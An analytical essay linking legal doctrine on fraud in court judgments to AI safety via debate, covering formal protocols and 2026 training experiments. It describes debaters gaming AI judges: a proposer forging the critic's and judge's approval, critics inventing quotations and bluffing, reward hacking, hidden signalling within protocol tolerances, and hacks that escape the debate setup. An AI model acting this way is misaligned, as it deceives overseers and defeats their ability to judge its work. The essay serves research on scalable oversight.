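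The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of American law, dropped the distinction in section 70 of its *Restatement (Second) of Judgments* (1982). The section allows a court to undo a judgment that resulted from corruption of the court or of the loser's lawyer, or that rests on a claim the winner knew to be fraudulent. The loser must have been diligent in discovering the fraud and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A loser who complains of false evidence must also have made a reasonable effort to find the truth during the original case, so it still matters how the loser used the chance to answer.

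The federal rule does not bind state courts, and several still distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic fraud. Maryland does, as the case of the forged power of attorney showed. California, Texas and Virginia also require extrinsic fraud for a late attack on a judgment, and Florida does after one year. New Jersey rejected Throckmorton outright in 1952. Indiana's rule is very similar to the federal one, but its appeals court held in 1987 that false evidence could not support a late attack, "whether denominated intrinsic or extrinsic or neither". The court called this area of law "muddy waters", and Weathers argued that the decision raised more questions than it answered.

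### England asks a different question

English courts never relied on this distinction in the same way. In *Takhar v Gracefield Developments* (2019), the UK Supreme Court went further and held that the victim of a fraud need not have been diligent.

Balber Takhar had transferred properties to a company she owned with relatives, and they later disagreed about the terms. At the trial, the relatives relied on a written agreement with what appeared to be her signature. She could not explain how the signature got there. The judge had refused to let her use a handwriting expert because she asked too late, and she lost. After the trial, a handwriting expert concluded that someone had copied the signature from another document.

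She would have had no case under Throckmorton, since the agreement was in evidence and she had every reason to dispute it. The UK Supreme Court allowed her to sue to set the judgment aside. It reasoned that a person who has won by deliberate fraud should not be able to keep the judgment by arguing that the victim ought to have discovered the fraud sooner. The justices left open whether the same rule applies if the loser had already alleged the fraud at trial, or had suspected it and deliberately decided not to investigate, as Hazel's lawyers might well have done.

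English law protects finality by other means, requiring that the fraud was conscious and deliberate and that it was an operative cause of the court's decision. Courts mainly consider how much the lie contributed to the result, and much less what the opponent could have done about it.

### One dispute with several kinds of fraud

*Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments* (2023), a decision of the English High Court, is a harder test of the line because the fraud took several forms. Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a small company, signed a twenty-year gas-processing contract with Nigeria in 2010 but never built the plant. It took Nigeria to arbitration, a private form of trial, in London, and the arbitrators awarded it $6.6 billion. With interest, the sum had passed $11 billion when Mr Justice Robin Knowles ruled that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud.

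He found that P&ID had knowingly relied on false evidence from one of its founders, Michael Quinn, about how the contract came about. P&ID had bribed Grace Taiga, a senior lawyer in Nigeria's petroleum ministry, at the time of the contract, and continued to pay her during the arbitration to keep her quiet. It had also obtained and kept Nigeria's confidential legal papers, which let it check whether Nigeria had discovered the bribery.

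Quinn's false statement, by itself, is ordinary intrinsic fraud. The payments to Taiga resemble Miller's example of the lawyer who secretly sells out a client, except that Taiga was not representing Nigeria in the arbitration. The stolen papers do not fit either category well. They did not stop Nigeria from saying anything, but P&ID learned from them what Nigeria was likely to say.

The three acts worked together, so sorting them separately is misleading. Nigeria could in principle have answered Quinn's statement, but P&ID was paying one of the people best able to contradict it, and could see from the papers that Nigeria had not discovered the secret. Because this corruption outside the hearing protected Quinn's lie, an honest opponent in Nigeria's position did not have a fair chance. Under the curability test, the whole scheme is therefore incurable, even though Quinn's statement alone would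 be curable.

Nigeria also accused its own arbitration lawyers of taking bribes to lose. Knowles did not accept that P&ID had corrupted them, but he criticised how Nigeria's side conducted its defence. It is hard for arbitrators to tell whether a defence is weak because the lawyers are corrupt or because they are incompetent.

### The case against the line, and the reply

One objection is that nobody can apply the distinction consistently. James William Moore and Elizabeth Rogers, whose 1946 article Wagner quotes, called the attempt "a journey into futility". In 1921, a writer in the *Columbia Law Review* had concluded that since courts could cite whichever Supreme Court decision suited them, "there is no federal rule at all". The record since then mostly supports these critics. Judges have classified the same glass company's article as both intrinsic and extrinsic fraud, and in the two decisions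 from Washington, one court changed its answer within a year.

Critics also say that a lie inside a trial can prevent a real contest as effectively as a trick outside it. If the rule is meant to protect a party's chance to be heard, it seems arbitrary to help someone who missed the hearing because of a false promise to settle but not someone who gave up because of false testimony, as the investor in *Graver v. Faurot* did.

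Defenders of the line appeal to finality, as Field and Miller had. In his Hazel-Atlas dissent, Roberts added that easy reopening would encourage losers to invent grounds for complaint. An Eighth Circuit case illustrates the worry. Louis Kemp, who had sold a seafood business, claimed fraud on the court to attack a judgment he had consented to more than five years earlier. The court rejected his claim, which he brought after passing up several chances to challenge the judgment.

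How much litigation would follow is uncertain. New Jersey's judges did not believe that allowing relief for perjury would lead to endless retrials, and Wagner quotes the argument that a litigant whose perjury has been exposed is unlikely to risk another trial. England has long reopened judgments for perjury and forgery without overwhelming its courts, though its demanding standard of proof may be part of the reason.

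The core of the distinction has survived everywhere. Courts that have dropped the words still treat a bribed judge as a special case, setting no deadline for challenging the judgment and giving little weight to whether the loser was careful. They disagree about false evidence, especially when the loser had a real but imperfect chance to expose it. So the objection that the line is unstable defeats Miller's version of it, but not the idea that corrupting the tribunal differs from lying to it.

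### What a borrower should be careful about

In AI debate, it is more useful to ask how a particular wrong works than to label it extrinsic or intrinsic. "Extrinsic" suggests something that happened outside the courtroom. Hartford's officials wrote their article two years before the lawsuit began, and Cohn left the money for his witness with a third man, yet in both cases the resulting falsehood came before the judges, where the other side could attack it. An AI debater that cites a source it secretly wrote is doing what Hartford did. Whether its opponent can challenge this depends on whether the opponent can find out who wrote the source, not on when or where the debater wrote it.

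The law lets judgments stand despite curable lies for the sake of finality, but AI debate should not adopt that rule either. A developer who discovers an invented citation in yesterday's debate can usually discard the verdict and run the debate again, because nobody has relied on it the way a land buyer relies on a court judgment. Undoing what a model has already learned from the verdict is harder.

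Hazel's silence is probably the most awkward precedent for debate. Its lawyers knew about the fraud and had witnesses available, but they said nothing because they thought other arguments were more likely to win, and later because a settlement paid better. A critic in an AI debate is in a similar position if it has room for only a few points and its reward depends on the verdict. It may attack a weak step in the argument instead of exposing a fabricated source. If the judge then relies on that source, as the Third Circuit relied on the article, the lie succeeds even though the opponent was honest, well informed and free to speak.

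## The 2018 debate proposal: what it assumes about its own setup

Hazel-Atlas's lawyers knew who had written the article and kept quiet because they expected to gain more by it. Irving and colleagues tried to design a contest that rewards each debater for exposing the other. They claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they hope that, if this is true, training will settle with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

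Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, notes that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly and does not analyse it. In Sornwanee's model, the debaters know the right answer to a question with two possible answers. They commit to answers one after another, then offer evidence, and each mainly wants the judge to pick its answer. With two debaters, both give the right answer if the truth is even slightly easier to support than the falsehood. If the truth is slightly harder to support, both give the wrong answer, and since they agree, no debate takes place and the judge has to accept their answer. Both results hold even if the debaters would weakly prefer the opposite outcome. With three debaters, that weak preference decides the answer, regardless of which answer is easier to support.

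### The PSPACE argument

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The theorem replaces the human judge with a fast computer program, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If Alice speaks alone, she wins when

∃x. H(q, x) = 1

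which means that there exists some statement x that makes the judge say yes. If Bob can reply with a statement y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

Now Alice needs a statement that makes the judge say yes for all of Bob's possible replies. Longer debates continue the alternation:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Extra turns let the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead a fast judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in turn-limited Go. The 2018 proposal presents this only as an analogy, since no real debater plays perfectly.

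Their example of counting prime numbers shows how the turns help. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100. There are really 25, and she has wrongly included 91. She must also say how many are below 50, and she gives the true figure, 15. That leaves 11 for the upper half, where Bob knows there are only 10, so he points to the upper half. Alice splits that range in turn, and they continue:

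| Range Bob points to | True number of primes | Alice's number |
|---|---|---|
| 50–99 | 10 | 11 |
| 75–99 | 4 | 5 |
| 87–99 | 2 | 3 |
| 87–93 | 1 | 2 |
| 91–93 | 0 | 1 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up at each split and that 91 is 7 × 13. Each split roughly halves the range, so even a count up to 2⁸⁰ needs only about eighty splits. Moving the error doesn't help Alice, because a false total always leaves a false figure in at least one half. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

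This only works if Bob points to the half that contains the error. If he points to the lower half, where Alice's 15 is correct, she can answer truthfully from then on. The judge will check one number, find no mistake, and approve a false total. In the formula, Bob's "for all" becomes a second "there exists", because both debaters are now choosing statements that make the judge say yes, as a single debater would.

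*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one step as wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step Bob disputes, and the other three are Alice's figures for it. The judge trusts neither debater, but can still approve a false result if Bob deliberately names a correct step.

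### What the argument takes as given

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three conditions for debate: the debaters have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues also wanted the debaters to be about equally able, and expected to achieve this by having a model debate a copy of itself. The conditions that matter most for the comparison with fraud are those a debater could destroy. The table shows how each kind of collateral corruption would spoil the debate about primes.

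| What the argument takes as given | Corruption that removes it | Effect on the debate about primes |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict depends only on the transcript | Tampering with the judge | The judge accepts that 91 is prime |
| The opponent can speak and wants to win | Silencing the opponent or buying it off | Bob never points to the range with the error |
| The evidence is true | Tampering with the evidence channel | The judge's calculator reports that 91 has no factors |
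| Someone enforces the rules | Changing the rules or the record | Alice alters an earlier figure after Bob has chosen a range |
| One side's gain is the other side's loss | Changing the reward | Bob wins whether or not he finds the error |

In the formula, tampering with the judge replaces H with a different program. The theorem is still true but no longer describes the actual debate. The evidence condition appears in the 2018 paper as a requirement that debaters be unable to fake the material they reveal, such as part of a web page.

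A small experiment in the 2018 paper suggests how much it matters whether a dishonest debater must commit to its answer in advance. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. With six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to commit to a false digit beforehand, and 74.4% when the opponent could adapt its story during the game. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

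The judge may also have to be bound by a rule. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine two economists, one arguing that raising the minimum wage helps productivity and the other that it hurts. A politician asks each for four historical examples. Both can find four, so the politician learns nothing from them. But suppose the politician announces beforehand that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name is irrelevant to wages, but the rule favours the economist with more examples to choose from, who probably has the better case. This works only if the politician sticks to the rule, because an economist who could get it changed afterwards to suit the examples already found could win without the better case.

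### The opponent as a safeguard

In section 5.8 of their paper, Irving and colleagues consider two attacks on the setup. A very capable system might manipulate a human judge through text alone, which they call a "mind hack". Or it might exploit a security flaw in the code that runs the debate and end the zero-sum contest, letting both debaters win every time.

"AI safety via debate" answers both attacks by arguing that Bob can win by pointing out what Alice is doing. It argues that one short sentence probably could not take control of a person's mind, so limiting the length of statements would force Alice to spread the manipulation over several turns, and Bob could object in between. Developers might also notice early hacks, for example if one debater suddenly started winning every time it spoke first. The paper acknowledges that this would miss a system that behaves well until its first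 successful hack frees it from control.

"AI Safety via Debate" expresses discomfort about relying on the opponent and describes an "uneasy dichotomy". A system is safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a sudden, serious lapse. But a system that is safe only because nobody has tried to cheat will probably not withstand someone who does. The paper also raises the concern that two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies, and that one could then return to lying and win for a while. Tampering may be worse in this respect, since a debater that has never met it in training has never been rewarded for recognising it.

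The reply seems sound if Bob notices the tampering before it succeeds, but it is much weaker afterward. A lawyer who learns that a juror has already taken a bribe needs to tell someone other than that juror. In the 2018 paper's debate game, Bob can speak only to the judge, and if Alice controls the judge, the judge can ignore his complaint.

*AI Safety via Debate* explains in section 5.10 why it does not reward both debaters whenever both are honest, even though training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Nobody has a definition of honesty precise enough to score, and debaters who share a reward could collude on lies that fit together. The method relies on each debater looking for the other's mistakes, so the code hack in section 5.8 is especially serious because it removes the opponent's motive to report it.

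### A worked illustration of tampering

The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. (Subtracting one half from each score makes the game exactly zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.) Suppose Alice has tampered with a debate, Bob has noticed, and the judge will still listen and award Bob the win if he reports the tampering.

| | Bob's score if he stays silent | Bob's score if he exposes it |
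|---|---|---|
| The tampering makes only Alice win | 0 | 1 |
| The tampering makes both sides win | 1 | 1 |

When only Alice benefits from the tampering, Bob gains a full point by exposing it. When both benefit, he gains nothing by exposing it, so even a small downside to speaking would make silence the better choice. If the tampering would also last, silence is clearly better. Staying silent through ten debates would earn Bob 10 points, while exposing Alice in the first would earn him 1 point and then about half of the remaining nine, or about 5.5 in total.

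This last comparison matters only for a debater that takes future debates into account. Irving and colleagues argued that remembering past debates would not change the best way to play, but their argument assumes that every game is zero-sum, and the tampering means that some are not.

Whether Alice gains by tampering for her own benefit depends on the probability p that Bob exposes her in time. Suppose she always wins if he does not and always loses if he does, so tampering wins with probability 1 − p. Two evenly matched debaters who play fairly each win half the time. Tampering therefore pays when

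1 − p > 1/2, or p < 1/2

Exposure takes several steps, so p can fall below one half even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose Bob notices the tampering 80% of the time, reports it before the verdict in 80% of those cases, and convinces the judge in 70% of the cases he reports. He then exposes Alice only about 45% of the time, so she still gains on average by tampering.

A debater with a weak case has more reason to cheat. If Alice would win a fair debate with probability w, tampering raises her chance of winning whenever p is below 1 − w. A debater that could defend its assigned false answer only one time in ten would gain from tampering unless Bob exposed it at least nine times in ten.

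Developers could add a penalty. If Alice lost four points for being exposed, on top of losing the debate, tampering against an evenly matched opponent would raise her expected score only when p was below one tenth. But for the game to stay zero-sum, Bob would have to receive those four points, which would give him a strong reason to make false accusations.

The debaters do not need to figure any of this out, because training reinforces whatever wins. It can also reinforce misleading a judge with ordinary arguments. Kenton and colleagues list making judges less hackable among the improvements that debate training still needs.

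### Flaws that neither debater can find

Lies inside the debate were also a problem, even when the opponent was honest and no one had tampered with the setup. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 experiments at OpenAI in which people debated tricky physics questions. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates were unreliable even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them.

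Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or claimed to have meant something else. The researchers changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim, and a debater could question separate copies of the opponent that could not talk to each other. A liar then had to settle the details in advance or risk giving inconsistent answers. Human debaters had to approximate the separate copies, for instance by playing in teams of two.

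These changes did not help with arguments too large for either debater to understand fully. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show where it went wrong. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a huge argument containing a small flaw that an honest opponent knew was there but could not find. Researchers later called these "obfuscated arguments."

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that such a number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that at least one range does, but he cannot tell which, so he has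 to guess and will probably pick a range where Alice is right.

The steps are the same as in the debate about counting primes. Bob succeeded there because the 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he could always find the false half. A real debater asked about primes with hundreds of digits might also have to guess.

By the curability test, an obfuscated argument is incurable under these rules, even though nobody has corrupted the judge, the evidence or the reward. Bob is honest and free to speak, but he can't show where the flaw is. Pio Pico was in a similar position when his lawyers suspected that Johnson had taken a bribe but had no proof. Their remedies differ, because Pico needed the evidence Cohn had hidden, while Bob needs rules that let him win without finding the flaw.

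### Three protocols for honest play

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob names one step, and the judge asks people only about that step. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation even against a liar with unlimited computing power. But Alice has to write everything out, which for a large piece of software would mean explaining every part of the code.

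The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets Alice go back to developing only part of the argument. She breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

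Some correct arguments also fail under this protocol. Bob can defeat an argument by doubting many of its parts a little, so an honest Alice needs one that stays convincing when some of its parts are uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An early version of their paper defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. The corrected guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy can depend on how Alice plays.

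A protocol from October 2026 removes these last two limits. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that honest play is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. Suppose the debaters agree that a claim is true if most of the relevant papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks one at random from those she listed as supporting it, and has at least a one in four chance of catching her:

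(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob would have little chance of finding it. He can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

By the same arithmetic as for tampering, a one in four chance of being caught is not enough to deter a lie between evenly matched debaters. Three independent runs raise the chance to about 58%. If each paper's claims must be broken down through three levels, the chance in a single run falls to 1 in 64, and Bob would need about 300 runs to be 99% sure of catching a lie. That is far fewer than the 970,299 items at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 parts at each level. The debate paper proves that no protocol can do much better on such problems if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot look inside the process that produces them.

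Repeating the debate protects against lies because Bob makes a fresh random choice each time, but it does little against tampering that affects every run. If Alice has corrupted the judge, for example, holding more debates before that judge doesn't make the result more reliable.

### The setup inside the proofs

All three protocols take the setup as given. The 2023 guarantee covers every possible strategy of a dishonest debater, but the proof defines a strategy only as a way of choosing messages. Even a liar with unlimited computing power cannot alter the judge's program in this model. The 2025 protocol defines Bob's payoff as the exact opposite of Alice's and draws its random numbers from a trusted source. In the 2026 protocol, everyone agrees at the start on how the smaller claims combine, and the final answer comes from a human judgment that the debaters cannot influence. Brown-Cohen and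 colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that human judgment is often wrong, and left open whether their results could hold if the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

Designers can make the protocol protect part of its own setup. The 2023 protocol needs random numbers, and a debater who controlled them could steer the outcome. Each debater therefore gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and the protocol uses the fractional part of their sum, which is random if either number is truly random. This protects the debate from one dishonest debater, provided the copies cannot communicate.

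A debater can follow every rule and still pass on hidden information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the 2023 protocol, in which the judge rejects one of Alice's probability estimates only if it is off by more than a set amount. Alice can shift her estimates up or down within that limit to encode information unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct. Bob cannot win by objecting, because each estimate is accurate enough under the rules. Holland, Zhu and Xue suggest an extra check for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which would limit this signalling but not rule out every hidden message.

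Another approach is to do without the opponent. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who checks a few steps at random. This leaves no opponent to corrupt, but someone could still tamper with the judge or the evidence. The method also covers fewer problems than a two-system debate. It works if a few wrong human judgments would not change the answer, or if the source of the judgments has a special mathematical structure. Other researchers have proved that no single-system method of this kind works for every computation that relies on outside judgments.

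### Training prover-estimator debate

A proof that honest play is the best strategy does not guarantee that training will find it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) in prover-estimator debate. The models argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and stronger models checked the final claims. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the smaller claims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout.

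Guan and Hou describe the failure as a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the systems can learn in training, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and their experiments cannot separate these explanations. They write in the abstract that the systems learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

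Their training also departed from the theory, because they trained the estimator to match the checkers' answers and did not reward it with the opposite of the prover's score. The two models were therefore not playing the zero-sum game that the proof describes. The researchers say their results do not refute the protocol, and that they did not test obfuscated arguments directly.

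## Debaters trained against an AI judge: two experiments of 2026

Two other experiments from 2026 made the debaters rivals, which Guan and Hou's training did not. In each, a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. The researchers had the right answers but kept them from the judge, so they could tell whether training had improved a debater's mathematics or only its ability to persuade the judge.

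### A frozen judge and a hidden answer key

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new AI system might pass the older one that supervises it.

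One model plays both debaters, under different instructions. Each debater reasons in private and then writes a response that the judge and the other debater can read. The judge decides only whether the proposer's final answer is right, and the researchers instruct it to ignore persuasive language. Each debater's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues ran the same training without a critic, and again with the answer key in place of the judge. The answer-key run gives a rough ceiling for what any judge could achieve.

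Reward alone cannot reveal reward hacking, since it rises whether the proposer is learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge. Counting the judge's correct verdicts is also a poor guide. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

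MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP counts the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. The following invented figures, for 100 solutions with one vote each, show how the measure exposes a fooled judge:

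| | Early in training | After the proposer learns to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The proposer solves no more problems in the second case than in the first, but its reward is a third higher. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the coefficient during training as their sign of reward hacking. The coefficient also falls when a judge becomes too harsh, so it can detect a critic that fools the judge as well as a proposer that does.

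### What the critic added

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell. The proposer's accuracy on the test problems climbed to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed steady for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between the judge working alone and the answer key:

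(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

Two percentage points is a modest gain. The 45% also depends on a single run with the answer key, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the results are, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more useful result is probably that accuracy lasted. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, where a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. A method that declines after its peak is dangerous in that situation, even if the peak is high. But training was slower, partly because only half of each batch went towards the proposer's solutions.

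It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained as well. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, off-the-shelf critics that were not trained alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using selection as a substitute for training. It sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected among them using scores from a weaker model acting as judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the critic's most effective attacks made no significant difference. The main test covered only 28 questions, and selection cannot uncover tricks that a model develops over a long training run. Still, much of the benefit could come from having a critic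 at all, whether or not it is trained to win.

### A proposer that wrote its opponent's lines

In the runs without a critic, the proposer began to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an absent critic, a behaviour especially close to fraud. It did this in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and almost every time by 60%.

Kenton and colleagues give an example. A boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The right answer is 704. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be on top of the pile after lunch, but the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive in the afternoon after they have typed some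 of the others.

After its solution, the proposer wrote a numbered review under the critic's name, Bob, which approved each step and concluded that "Bob can't find flaws." It then wrote an explanation for the judge that also endorsed the answer, 128, and ended with several lines about being rewarded. The judge accepted the answer.

These characters appeared in the proposer's instructions, which described an opponent called Bob who would look for errors and a judge who might be less capable than the proposer. Parts of the passage repeat phrases from those instructions, so some of it may be private planning that ended up in the public answer. Either way, the training algorithm reinforces whatever text comes before a high reward.

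The example does not prove that the impersonation won the vote. The judge's written decision repeats the proposer's mistaken assumption and never mentions the fake endorsements. Kenton and colleagues report only that impersonation, confident language, mathematical shortcuts and declaring a problem flawed were each associated with high reward for wrong answers. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the text it was reading.

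With a real critic in the debate, the proposer did not show this behaviour late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The researchers do not know exactly which behaviours debate prevents, or why. One plausible explanation is that a fake surrender by Bob has little effect when the real Bob speaks next.

Justice Miller's list of extrinsic frauds includes a lawyer who claims to represent a party that never hired him and helps the other side win. A proposer that writes Bob's concession for him does much the same thing. In the runs without a critic, the wrong could not be cured because there was no opponent to object. In a real debate, the critic could cure it by telling the judge in one sentence that it wrote none of those lines.

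That reply works only if the judge can tell who wrote what. Impersonating the judge is more serious in this respect, because a weak model might mistake a forged ruling for its own earlier reasoning and weigh it against the critic's denial. Developers can remove the doubt by having their software label each debater's text in a way that neither debater can imitate. This safeguard protects the record of the debate, as a court clerk does, so impersonation is the behaviour in these experiments closest to collateral corruption.

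### The critic and the word limit

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for each word over the limit. Training was stable under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held. The researchers now think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

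A critic can sometimes expose an error in a hundred words. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and its answer relied on a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. But some errors take longer to explain. The word limit exists to keep the judge from being overwhelmed, but it applies to honest and dishonest critics alike, so it may prevent an honest critic from fully explaining such an error.

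A judge's preference for length is hard to correct through argument. A long critique may contain no false statements for the proposer to refute, and the proposer's only effective response might be to write even more. The problem has to be fixed by changing the rules or using a better judge.

Under the word limits, the critic mostly pointed to steps the proposer had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the question, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. Its instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Training also overrode instructions to deceive. When the researchers told the proposer to produce convincing wrong answers, it obeyed at first, but further training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

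Some of the critic's objections were bluffs. In one debate it claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself about when a formula applied, but the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its decisions to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and bluffing became the critic's main strategy. The critic made up quotations from the proposer's solution, accused the proposer of misreading the question, and wrote in bold and capital letters.

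The critic spoke last, so the proposer had no chance to point out a made-up quotation, though this should have been the easiest kind of lie to expose because the judge had the real solution. When the researchers gave the proposer a reply, the judge's coefficient held up better and the proposer's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the stronger judge. Because the reply made the same false claim curable, this is perhaps the best experimental support for the curability test, although the researchers call it only a tentative sign that extra turns help.

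The proposer's replies were not well reasoned either. It matched the critic's use of capital letters and accused the critic in return. The extra turn brought no benefit with the stronger judge, which could check the quotations itself.

### The last word

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic exploited the judge more thoroughly. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was a much smaller Llama model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters. The problems came from an easier set of competition mathematics. In the longest debate format, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic made a final statement.

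The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it was correct, usually by insisting that it was not a complete proof. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to approve the solution in its first statement and condemn it in its last. After about fifty training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge and saw the same pattern, but it developed more slowly and was less extreme.

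The sudden reversal works like one of the frauds on Miller's list, the false promise to settle. The critic first approves the proposer's solution, which leaves the proposer nothing to answer in its reply, and then attacks once the proposer has no turns left. Under the curability test this is incurable, even though the critic has tampered with nothing and broken no rule. Developers could fix the problem by having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or by forbidding new objections in the last turn.

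Speaking second gives the critic an advantage even in a two-turn debate, because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a proposer that must satisfy the judge despite a determined critic has to give a very convincing solution. They also keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they care about the critic's conduct mostly for its effect on that answer.

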